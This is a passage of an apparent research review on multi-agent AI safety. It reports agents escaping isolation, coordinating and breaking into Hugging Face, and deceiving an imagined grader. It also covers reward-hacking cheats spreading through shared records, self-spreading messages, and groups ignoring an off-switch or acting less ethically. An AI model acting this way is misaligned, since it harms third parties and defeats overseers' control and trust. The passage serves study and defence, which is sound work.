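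Following the rule did much less to catch mistakes. When the agents could send their full logs, untrained reviewers accepted 18 of 26 wrong answers and trained ones accepted 15 of 28 (counts inferred from the reported percentages). The training taught agents to wait for the evidence, but judging it well is a separate skill. The method also needs an automatic check that the evidence arrived, and the agents must not be able to falsify that check.

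### A message board for agents meant to work alone

In July 2026, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how some of them escaped their isolation, found one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

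OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts and the messages the agents had exchanged. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The main message board began on 8 July, when an agent that had judged its task impossible left a note asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. About 95% ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

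Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the secret strings without solving the tasks. They could have submitted the strings for full marks, but they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that a grader would inspect their transcripts for the right method. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents spent days trying to fool the imagined grader, and OpenAI found that this did not improve their scores.

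This is another way that agents can end up with a different objective from the one their designers intended. OpenAI wanted to measure skill, and its test rewarded a correct string, but the agents sought the approval of a grader they imagined.

### How the agents divided the work

The agent that founded the board was running out of budget, so it handed its notes to another agent with the same task and more budget left. The successor delegated work instead of doing everything itself. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. Other agents specialised in communication, searching for information or recruiting volunteers.

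The agents also invented rules for working together. An agent could claim ownership of a shared file, ask others to hold off, or announce a plan and wait for a veto. When one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. These rules often failed. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. Some agents complained that they had asked for a pause and their peers had overwritten their work anyway.

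Some agents gave up their own task to work for the group. One wrote in its reasoning, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Several volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, so that the others could learn about the grader. Recruiters pressured agents that hesitated. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding, whereas the selfish learners in Cleanup left the cleaning to others.

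However, many volunteers believed they had little to lose, because they had already seen the secret string for their task and expected the imagined grader to disqualify them for it. The few who still had large budgets and some hope of success are better evidence that agents put the group first.

Most agents joined the attack because they thought it would help with the test. An AI classifier looked for motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and each agent could have several:

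| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining resources the group could share | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely.

### Agents that refused

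A few agents declined to join the attack, one of them after reasoning that what it saw was "clearly unethical." Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and a third vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. The agent that had asked obeyed. OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

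Objections seldom lasted. One agent recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if it had been authorised. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Across all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

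The 90% figure does not apply to ordinary agents. Most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never used the board, and those that found it had usually been looking for a way to cheat. Anderson makes this point in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems. The agents may have followed their peers so readily because the peers gave them an excuse for what they were already doing. Experiments on copying can separate the influence of peers from the agents' existing tendency to cheat, because researchers control what each agent sees.

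### Three explanations

OpenAI gives three main explanations for how its models came to behave this way, and the evidence for them differs in strength.

Impossible tasks have the clearest link to the incident. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken through the specified flaw. The unsolved share may be lower because a model can sometimes get the right string in another way. Agents were also more likely to join the board when allowed to reason for longer. Impossible tasks explain why agents began to look for a workaround, but an agent given one could also have stopped and reported the problem.

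Training that rewarded cheating could explain why the agents did not stop. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found the original, copied it and received a full reward. OpenAI's records also showed that agents probed their surroundings for such shortcuts more and more over one of the training runs behind the research model, as expected if reward reinforced the habit. But OpenAI did not train a second model without those rewards, so the trend cannot show how much they contributed to the attack.

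The third explanation is about why the agents cooperated. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to one another through an official tool, and believes this habit spread to situations without the tool. In rare cases during training, an agent left a note for itself on shared infrastructure. Other agents found the note, realised they were not alone and began exchanging answers. During the run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

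This pattern fits the explanation but does not establish it. A capable model might work out for itself that a thousand agents with the same problem should pool their findings. To test this, OpenAI could train otherwise similar models with and without the collaboration tool, then give them all the same impossible tasks and a place to leave notes. Anderson notes that the answer matters for the future. If the habit comes from a particular kind of training, developers can change that training, but the problem is harder to remove if models learn to seek allies because allies are useful.

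The three causes probably worked together. Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for help, rewards for cheating made them familiar with forbidden routes, and training in teamwork made other agents seem worth obeying. Removing any one of these causes might have prevented the attack, but one incident is not enough to tell which removal would have.

### Where the three accounts differ

OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary cause of the incident. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the grader worked. Their classifier labelled this as the main motive for about 60% of the agents that joined at the peak, and finding solutions or earlier attempts as the main motive for about 30%, although the two were often hard to tell apart. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not stop agents that already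 have them and want to deceive the grader.

The accounts also differ on how much the agents' ethical concerns mattered. OpenAI presents the refusals as a sign that some ethical limits held. Wijk and colleagues describe similar cases but stress that these concerns rarely changed what an agent did.

The researchers' report is independent in important ways, since they took no payment and chose many of their own analyses. But OpenAI supplied the data, could remove confidential details, and set the limits of the inquiry. Those limits excluded the causes in training, so the report neither confirms nor refutes OpenAI's three explanations. The researchers also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read millions of words. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and agents running the same model had taken part in the attack.

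Anderson is more concerned with what the incident implies for other groups. Because nearly all the agents ran the same model, a situation that made one misbehave was likely to make many misbehave together. Anderson also argues that dangerous groups will tend to have ambitious goals, because an agent with a modest goal seldom needs help. The incident only partly supports this argument. The agents did look for help when they were stuck, but they were only trying to pass a test.

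Anderson relied mainly on a talk that OpenAI's researchers gave in early August and knew of no agents that had tried to stop the group. OpenAI later described agents that did try, by blocking data transfers.

### What the test conditions leave uncertain

The agents' task was to attack software, and they worked under conditions that customers would not normally encounter. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests. The agents also lacked the usual instructions to stay within bounds, no second model reviewed their risky actions, and no monitor read their reasoning. Some had far larger budgets than OpenAI's products offer.

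In a later OpenAI test that included the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Even so, it takes only one agent to start a group. For example, if each of 20,000 agents had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a message board, about 20 would do so. If safeguards made this a hundred times less likely, there would still be about an 18% chance that at least one agent would start a board, and the others might then find it.

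The 700 attackers read the same messages and mostly ran the same model, so they are not 700 separate pieces of evidence. A different first message might have led nearly all of them to do something else. The incident proves that such a group can form, but it provides little evidence about how often one would form under normal conditions, or whether a group with a different task would go as far.

According to Anderson, there was similar coordination among copies of another company's model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, which used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs of a UK AI Security Institute test. This was also a cybersecurity test, so it does not show how agents behave in ordinary work.

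### What OpenAI changed in training

By late August 2026, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and was keeping its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested on a smaller scale. It also began requiring developers to monitor the agents' reasoning in all training that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In its retrospective tests, such a monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

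It announced three changes to what the models learn:

- More graders assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. They reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.
- New training environments teach agents to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them.
- Others teach agents to keep to their original task and permissions over long periods, even when they come across new tools or persuasive peers.

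The reward for stopping addresses a real gap. Suppose an agent thinks its task is broken with probability *b*. If the task is sound, carrying on earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. If it is broken, cheating earns the same reward with probability 0.2. Reporting a task that really is broken earns *s*, and reporting a sound one earns nothing. Reporting is the better choice if

$$bs > 0.8\,(1-b) + 0.2\,b$$

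With *s* = 0, the agent should never report, even if it is certain the task is broken. With *s* = 1, it should report once *b* exceeds one half. If graders also catch every cheat, the threshold falls to 0.44. The reward must depend on whether the task is actually broken, or agents will learn to give up on hard tasks.

Teaching agents to distrust one another is harder to get right, because they still have to cooperate when their users want them to. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals, refused to pay refunds and formed illegal cartels in a simulated competition between vending businesses. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training and to training on business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which was trained without either. OpenAI's August account gives no results for its own new training, so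 it does not show whether agents can learn to refuse a bad instruction from a peer and still accept a good one.

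## How behaviour spreads through a shared record

Agents can pick up a habit from one another even if their weights never change. One agent writes something in a shared record, others read it, and some imitate it in their own entries, which more agents then read. Habits on OpenAI's message board could spread this way. Such a habit stays in the record, unlike one learned from experience shared in training, so an agent that never reads the record cannot pick it up there.

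### Copying on a public wiki

In May and June 2026, AI agents found that they could edit a few small German wikis from inside their test environments. OpenAI was testing the agents on timed questions about public statistics, and the agents used the wikis to pass questions and answers to later agents with the same task. No agent remembered anything after its run, so what one group learned could reach the next only through the wiki pages.

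De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, compared what 1,201 usernames wrote with what they could have seen beforehand. The agents copied roughly in proportion to what was visible. For example, some pages called the fourth round of a task "R4" and others "#4". If a share ρ of the uses on a page take form A, the chance that a newcomer also writes A is

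$$P(A \mid \rho) = \mu_A + (1-\mu_A-\mu_B)\,\rho$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the chance of writing A when the page shows only B, and $\mu_B$ is the chance of writing B when it shows only A. Their sum averages 0.09 for terms coined on the wiki and 0.28 for typographic habits, such as capitalization, which the model already had before it read the wiki.

These numbers determine how long an early writer's choice lasts. If each batch of agents sees only what the previous batch wrote, the gap between the current share and its long-run value is multiplied by $1-\mu_A-\mu_B$ per batch. After ten batches, 39% of an early lead remains for a coined term but only 4% for a typographic habit. An early writer can therefore establish a new procedure or name more easily than it can change an old habit.

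The logs show only what agents could have read, and agents on the same page often had the same task, so some of the agreement may have causes other than reading. Agents can also copy often without copying well. In a search game described in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), language-model agents copied more than people did, but the correlation between an agent's copying and its payoff was only 0.25, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for agents that ran standard search algorithms.

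### A simple spreading model

Suppose that *r* agents read each entry and each reader has a probability *p* of repeating the habit in an entry of its own. One entry then leads to

$$R = r \times p$$

new entries on average. The habit tends to grow if *R* is above 1 and to die out if it is below 1.

As a hypothetical example, if six agents read each entry and a quarter of them copy it, then *R* = 1.5, and a single entry leads to about 58 new entries in the tenth step. If only three agents read each entry, *R* falls to 0.75, and the first entry and all its descendants total four on average.

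Growth slows once most readers have already met the habit. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the share *S* of a large, randomly linked group that a big outbreak reaches:

$$S = 1 - e^{-RS}$$

With *R* = 1.5, this is 58%. In this model, a single entry also has a 58% chance of starting a big outbreak, since a habit can randomly die out before it spreads far.

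Some agents may also start the habit without having seen it. If 2% do so and *R* is 0.75, about 0.02 / (1 − 0.75) = 8% of agents end up with the habit. Keeping *R* below 1 therefore limits a habit but does not eliminate it.

### Twenty thousand agents and a faulty test

The largest experiments on this kind of spread are by Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. There were 17 of them, all preregistered, with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. (An agent that worked for several rounds counts once per round, and about 80% of the total ran GPT-5.6 Luna.)

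Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code for particular test inputs and told them to write "ABORT" and explain why if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that input.

In most team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check usually labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. As a result, agents could see cheating code marked "accepted" and honest code that failed the tests marked "rejected".

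When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of this difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents that read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not read it. The first cheats were spontaneous in that the agents had no example to copy, but the instructions had hinted at what would be accepted.

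### After one accepted cheat

In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison is not randomised, because the record contained what teammates had actually done, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads its teammates to cheat too.

Vaid therefore ran other experiments with prepared records, so that the design decided which agents saw a cheat. These give the percentage of agents that cheated:

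| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 17 | 9 |
| 1 | 96 | 58 | 86 |
| 3 | 100 | 68 | 94 |

A single example caused most of the damage. But Luna's baseline was 44%, so the jump from 4% to 94% overstates the example's effect on that model.

Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing a cheat that had been accepted, as did two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

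Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found nearly the opposite ranking with older models. They trained small models to cheat and showed those models' code to other models. After seeing ten examples of code that changed how test results were reported, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. GPT-5.5 cheated in about 25% of cases where it could revise its code after a failed test. This study and Vaid's used different models, cheats and tasks, so neither supports a general ranking of companies.

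### Rejected cheats and new tasks

Agents copied a cheat less often when the record showed that it had been rejected, but many still copied it. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat (34%) also cheated. Some or all of the 59 might have cheated without seeing the rejected entry, since 0% to 44% of agents cheated in Vaid's other experiments with empty records.

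Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may supply a method that works. The evidence suggests both matter. The sentence about acceptance raised cheating even though it contained no code, and an anonymous piece of cheating code raised cheating among single agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission, but other agents can still see the method.

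Cheating also carried over to a second problem whose record was empty. In a randomised comparison, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem went on to cheat on the second in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a gap that chance could explain. Most of the carry-over therefore came through the conversation rather than the notes.

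### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether one cheat could spread through a large group. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code.

Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none. This is consistent with cheating spreading between neighbours, but apart from planting the first cheater, Vaid did not randomly assign which agents had cheating neighbours. An agent and its neighbours may all cheat more in later rounds because they have seen honest code fail.

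The timing shows that copying was not the only cause. On one of the two problems, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% three rounds later. The planted cheater had six neighbours among the 191 live agents, so copying could explain at most about 3 of the 11 percentage points. Seeing teammates fail may also have led agents to cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none of those with an empty record did.

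On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, although each of those networks also contained a planted cheater. In the spreading model, this corresponds to a practically zero chance of copying. A behaviour that spreads widely through a group on one task may therefore not spread on another.

The effect of the network's shape was less clear. Cheating reached 34% when links were random and 26% when an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

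### Warnings from honest agents

Warnings did more to limit the spread. Cheating in the networks reached 12% when the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, compared with 30% when they didn't. Vaid assigned the warnings, so they probably caused the reduction.

In small teams, the effect of a warning depended on where it appeared. A warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 when the cheat had no label. When agents saw a record of six teammates, one of whom had cheated, 61 of 80 cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. But when an honest agent put a note above its own code in the record, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 without the note.

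The chat warning lost most of its benefit when the record labelled the cheat as accepted. After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated if the cheat had that label and 20% if it had no label. Vaid concludes that warnings should arrive before a system accepts the work. That is sensible, but the experiment varied the label and not the timing, so it doesn't show whether an early warning would still work if the cheat was later accepted.

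### Conventions that no single agent prefers

A group can also settle on a choice that its members did not prefer individually. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from groups of 24. Both agents picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its own last five meetings, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group.

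With all four models tested, the whole group converged on one letter, usually within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 did so too. Each agent's choices entered its partners' memories and influenced what they chose next, although the agents had no common record.

Some letters won more often than others, even when single agents had no preference. With only Q and M to choose from, agents running Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time in their first meeting, which is indistinguishable from a coin toss. By the third meeting they picked it 56.3% of the time. The bias lay in how they reacted to a history:

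| First meeting | Second meeting | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | M, 84.8% of the time |
| Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | Q, 45.1% of the time |

The two histories are mirror images, so an unbiased agent would return to its original letter equally often in both. This bias appears only after the agent has met others, so tests of an agent with an empty memory cannot detect it.

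Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. Groups running Llama 3.1 sometimes abandoned their weaker letter even when no such agents were added. Designers therefore have no universal tipping point to rely on.

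### Ideas that ask to be passed on

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, looked for messages that, once adopted, lead agents to pass them on. They had a language model rewrite candidate messages over several generations and kept those that spread best. The topics ranged from love of whales to the supremacy of AI over people.

In one setting, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation between meetings, so an idea could survive only in their files. One of these files became part of the agent's instructions at the start of every session. Agents that had stored the message there passed it on in 55% of meetings, while those that had stored it elsewhere did so in 17%, mostly because they did not bring it up. With a 55% chance of copying, a message needs about two contacts per agent to grow. With 17%, it needs about six. (The agents chose where to store the message,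 so those that chose the instructions may also have been more taken with it.)

A short paragraph in the agents' instructions warning them about self-spreading ideas stopped the messages from spreading almost completely, and warned agents often persuaded others to delete the message. Harmful messages spread less than benign ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on any of the tested action messages, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In a simulated social network, none of the messages spread well through posts alone. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the threat is real but currently limited, though they tested only messages that their own procedure produced.

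### Traits without visible content

A warning about suspicious messages helps only if readers can recognise them. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied a bias that the messages never name. They told the first of six agents in a chain to love a three-digit number, such as 613. In the small model Qwen2.5-7B, this number makes "lion" a more likely answer to a question about favourite animals. The agents discussed the number and passed along enthusiasm for it. The analysis excluded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

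Talking about numbers also changed the answers, so the fair comparison is with random numbers. The first agent named the lion about 20 times as often on average with the selected numbers as with random ones, and the sixth agent about twice as often. By the sixth agent, the effect remained statistically clear for only three of the ten animals.

The effect on honesty was much smaller. In a chain of three agents, Weckbecker and colleagues compared numbers that made the model more truthful with numbers that made it less so. The average difference in correct answers was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. The conversation itself had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 78.7% to between 70% and 75% whichever number the agents discussed. The hidden trait is therefore real but weak. The link between a number and an animal depends on the model, so a group with several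 different models should pass the trait on less well.

### Why some habits spread and others fade

Cheating spread so well in Vaid's experiments partly because honest work could not pass. Hu and colleagues show why this matters. Suppose that each agent sees *k* pieces of code that passed the tests, of which a small share *x* are cheats. The chance of seeing one cheat is about *kx*, and an agent that sees one copies it successfully with probability θ. If agents otherwise produce passing honest code with probability *u*, the share of cheats in the next generation is about *Rx*, with

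$$R = \frac{k\,\theta}{u}$$

For example, suppose *k* = 5 and θ = 0.1. If honest code passes 80% of the time, *R* is 0.63 and the cheat fades, but if it passes only 30% of the time, *R* is 1.67 and the cheat spreads. In Vaid's tasks, *u* was zero for honest code, so cheats were the only accepted examples. Hu and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this: when an agent combined several candidate solutions, cheats almost never survived if an honest candidate had also passed.

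A copied cheat also helps the agent that reads it with its own task, whereas a message about whales distracts the agent. The tests preserve the part of a cheat that works, because altered versions that no longer pass disappear. Ideas aren't filtered this way, and in one of Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, a message about American dominance gradually turned into a concern for the stability of Linux. In one of Hu and colleagues' chains, by contrast, the cheat became more common as agents added increasingly persuasive comments to justify it.

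A general warning was effective against ideas that openly asked for obedience, but many of Vaid's agents cheated despite having been given an explicit rule against it. The two results are compatible if agents distrust a stranger's open call for obedience more than a teammate's code that has passed the tests, but no experiment has compared both kinds of message in the same setting.

### Choices for the designer of a record

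| Choice | What is known | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Admit work only after hidden tests | Should stop the record from approving cheats that fit only the visible tests | No, Vaid proposes it |
| Have a reviewer check work first | Blocks most cheats, but most reviewers let more through if they see that the visible tests passed | Yes |
| Label cheats as rejected or reversed | Reduces copying, but many agents still copy | Yes |
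| Remove rejected cheats from view | Should take away the method as well as the permission | No |
| Split readers into separate groups | Caps an outbreak at the size of one group | Only in theory |
| Keep the record out of agents' standing instructions | Ideas stored there spread about three times as often | Observed, not randomised |
| Send warnings through the team chat | Works well before acceptance and poorly after it | Yes, for labels but not for timing |
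| Put warnings in notes beside the code | Made almost no difference | Yes |

Hu and colleagues' reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions, so a strict gate loses useful work. Designers can reduce this loss by holding doubtful entries for a second check instead of deleting them, and by hiding the results of the visible tests from the reviewer.

Limiting who can read the record has a similar drawback. Splitting 256 agents into 16 separate groups of equal size would keep any one cheat from reaching more than 16 agents, but it would also limit the spread of useful shortcuts and warnings to 16 agents. Only a check that separates good entries from bad ones can lower *R* for cheats and leave it high for everything else. Without such a check, a separate channel for sending warnings to every group would at least let them spread further than the cheats.

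## Testing the group as a whole

Most safety tests examine one agent at a time, so they miss behaviour that appears only when agents interact, such as the letter bias that Ashery and colleagues found. In August 2026, Anderson found hardly any tests of several agents together in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Researchers who do study groups of agents usually keep to one fixed group size, according to City St George's.

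### Two agents that each accept correction

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that a group of corrigible agents need not be corrigible.

In the game, each agent can act immediately, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The agents are unsure how much their actions are worth. The person knows, but sometimes chooses badly. An agent is individually corrigible if waiting is at least as good as its other options when all the other agents are off. A group is corrigible if all the agents waiting is an equilibrium and there is no equilibrium in which an agent would do worse by waiting.

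In one example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager oversees both. The campaigns are worth $u_1$ and $u_2$ if they run alone. If both run, they split the budget 40/60 and are worth $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives what agent 1 and agent 2 each expect:

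| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent is off, each agent prefers to wait, because its expected value is 0.49 if it waits and 0.48 if it launches. Each would therefore pass a test on its own. But if both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, which raises its expected value from 0.03 to 0.10. Neither can gain by changing back, so the only equilibrium is for both to ignore the manager. Both agents have a lower expected value in that equilibrium than if they had both waited.

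They launch because a waiting agent leaves the manager free to run only the other campaign, which it expects to lose money. In general, an agent whose belief about an action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ prefers to wait if

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

where β measures how erratically the person chooses. With β = 1, the limit for a lone agent is 0.5, so 0.48 just passes. When the other agent acts, the same rule applies to the agent's marginal contribution, which is the quantity a difference reward measures. For agent 1 this is $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2 - u_2 = 0.4(u_1 - u_2)$, with a mean of 0.384 and a limit of only 0.16. The failure is not confined to agents near the 0.5 limit. Both launching is an equilibrium whenever each agent expects more than 0.3 from its own campaign and an equal loss from the other.

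If the values of the actions add up, an agent's marginal contribution equals its value alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in this case, a group of individually corrigible agents is also corrigible, whatever its size.

The model assumes that agents choose at the same moment, cannot communicate, know each other's beliefs and can override the switch. It also needs a manager who can make mistakes, since waiting would never be worse if the manager always chose correctly. The proof shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it would occur with real agents. A practical test would be to order one agent to wait while leaving its teammate free to act.

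### Organisations that act less ethically than one agent

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found a related gap in experiments. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running the same model, Claude Opus 4.1. Ten tasks asked a consultancy to write a business proposal for a situation modelled on a case where a US federal agency penalised a company. Another asked a software team to build a news recommender, although misinformation attracted more views. The last was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

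All scores ran from 0 to 1. A language model graded the proposals for business value and for agreement with the principles on which Anthropic trains Claude. In the software tasks, the ethics score depended on how much misinformation the system recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed. The table gives the team's score minus the single agent's:

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
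|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

In one case, a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable borrowers and suggested financial health programmes. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. According to Shen and colleagues, the team planned to find customers in low-income areas and offer them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. The team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

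Single agents refused tasks more often, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap. On the original seven-point ethics scale, the gap was 2.92 points with refusals included and 2.27 with them excluded. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them also gave the teams lower marks, an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

The transcripts suggest two causes. First, agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, left ethics out of their work, while a single agent saw the whole problem. Second, when some agents raised concerns, the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers did not reliably help. In one run, an agent approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

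Shen and colleagues deliberately set profit against ethics, so their results do not show how often the gap would appear in ordinary work. The gap also varied by model. With Opus 4.5, it almost vanished in two settings but stayed the same in the third, and GPT models showed it in only some scenarios. Still, *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* reports a similar effect. It tested six models on moral dilemmas, and all six found directly harming one person to benefit others more acceptable after discussing it in twos or threes than when they reasoned alone.

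### Total, equality and sustainability

The first thing to measure is what the group achieves. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, argue that no single number is enough when agents have mixed motives. They studied 12 agents in an apple-picking game much like Harvest. For *N* agents and an episode of *T* steps, they calculate

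$$U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i, \qquad E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i$$

and average the results over episodes. Here $R_i$ is agent *i*'s total reward and $t_i$ is the average time step at which it collects a reward. *U* measures efficiency, *E* equality and *S* sustainability.

Suppose two groups of four agents each collect 100 apples in 1,000 steps:

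| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Apples per agent | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 70, 10, 10, 10 |
| When they collect them | Evenly throughout | Evenly over the first 200 steps |
| Efficiency *U* | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Equality *E* | 1 | 0.55 |
| Sustainability *S* | About 500 | About 100 |

The totals are identical, but group 2 has no apples left in its field by step 200. In a test twice as long, group 1 could collect 200 apples and group 2 would still have 100.

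The other two measures can also mislead. A group that waits and then picks every apple in the last 100 steps has a high *S*, so designers should also check how many apples are left. The lowest possible *E* is 1/*N* rather than zero, which matters when comparing groups of different sizes. A low *E* is a failure only if *G* includes fairness.

In Perolat and colleagues' experiment, efficiency was near its highest at the start of training, when the agents moved at random. They then became so good at finding apples that they destroyed the supply, and collected less than half as many as before. Finally, they learned to hit each other with a beam that removed the target for 25 steps. With fewer agents picking at any moment, the apples recovered, and efficiency rose slightly above its original level. Efficiency alone would not have shown that the agents were preserving the apples by fighting, but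 a fourth measure, the number of agents in play at each step, did.

### Coordinated or merely alike

A good result does not prove that agents are coordinating, since they may all be doing the same thing. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests for the difference with a guessing game. Ten agents each choose a number from 0 to 50, and the sum has to match a hidden target. They cannot see each other's guesses and learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

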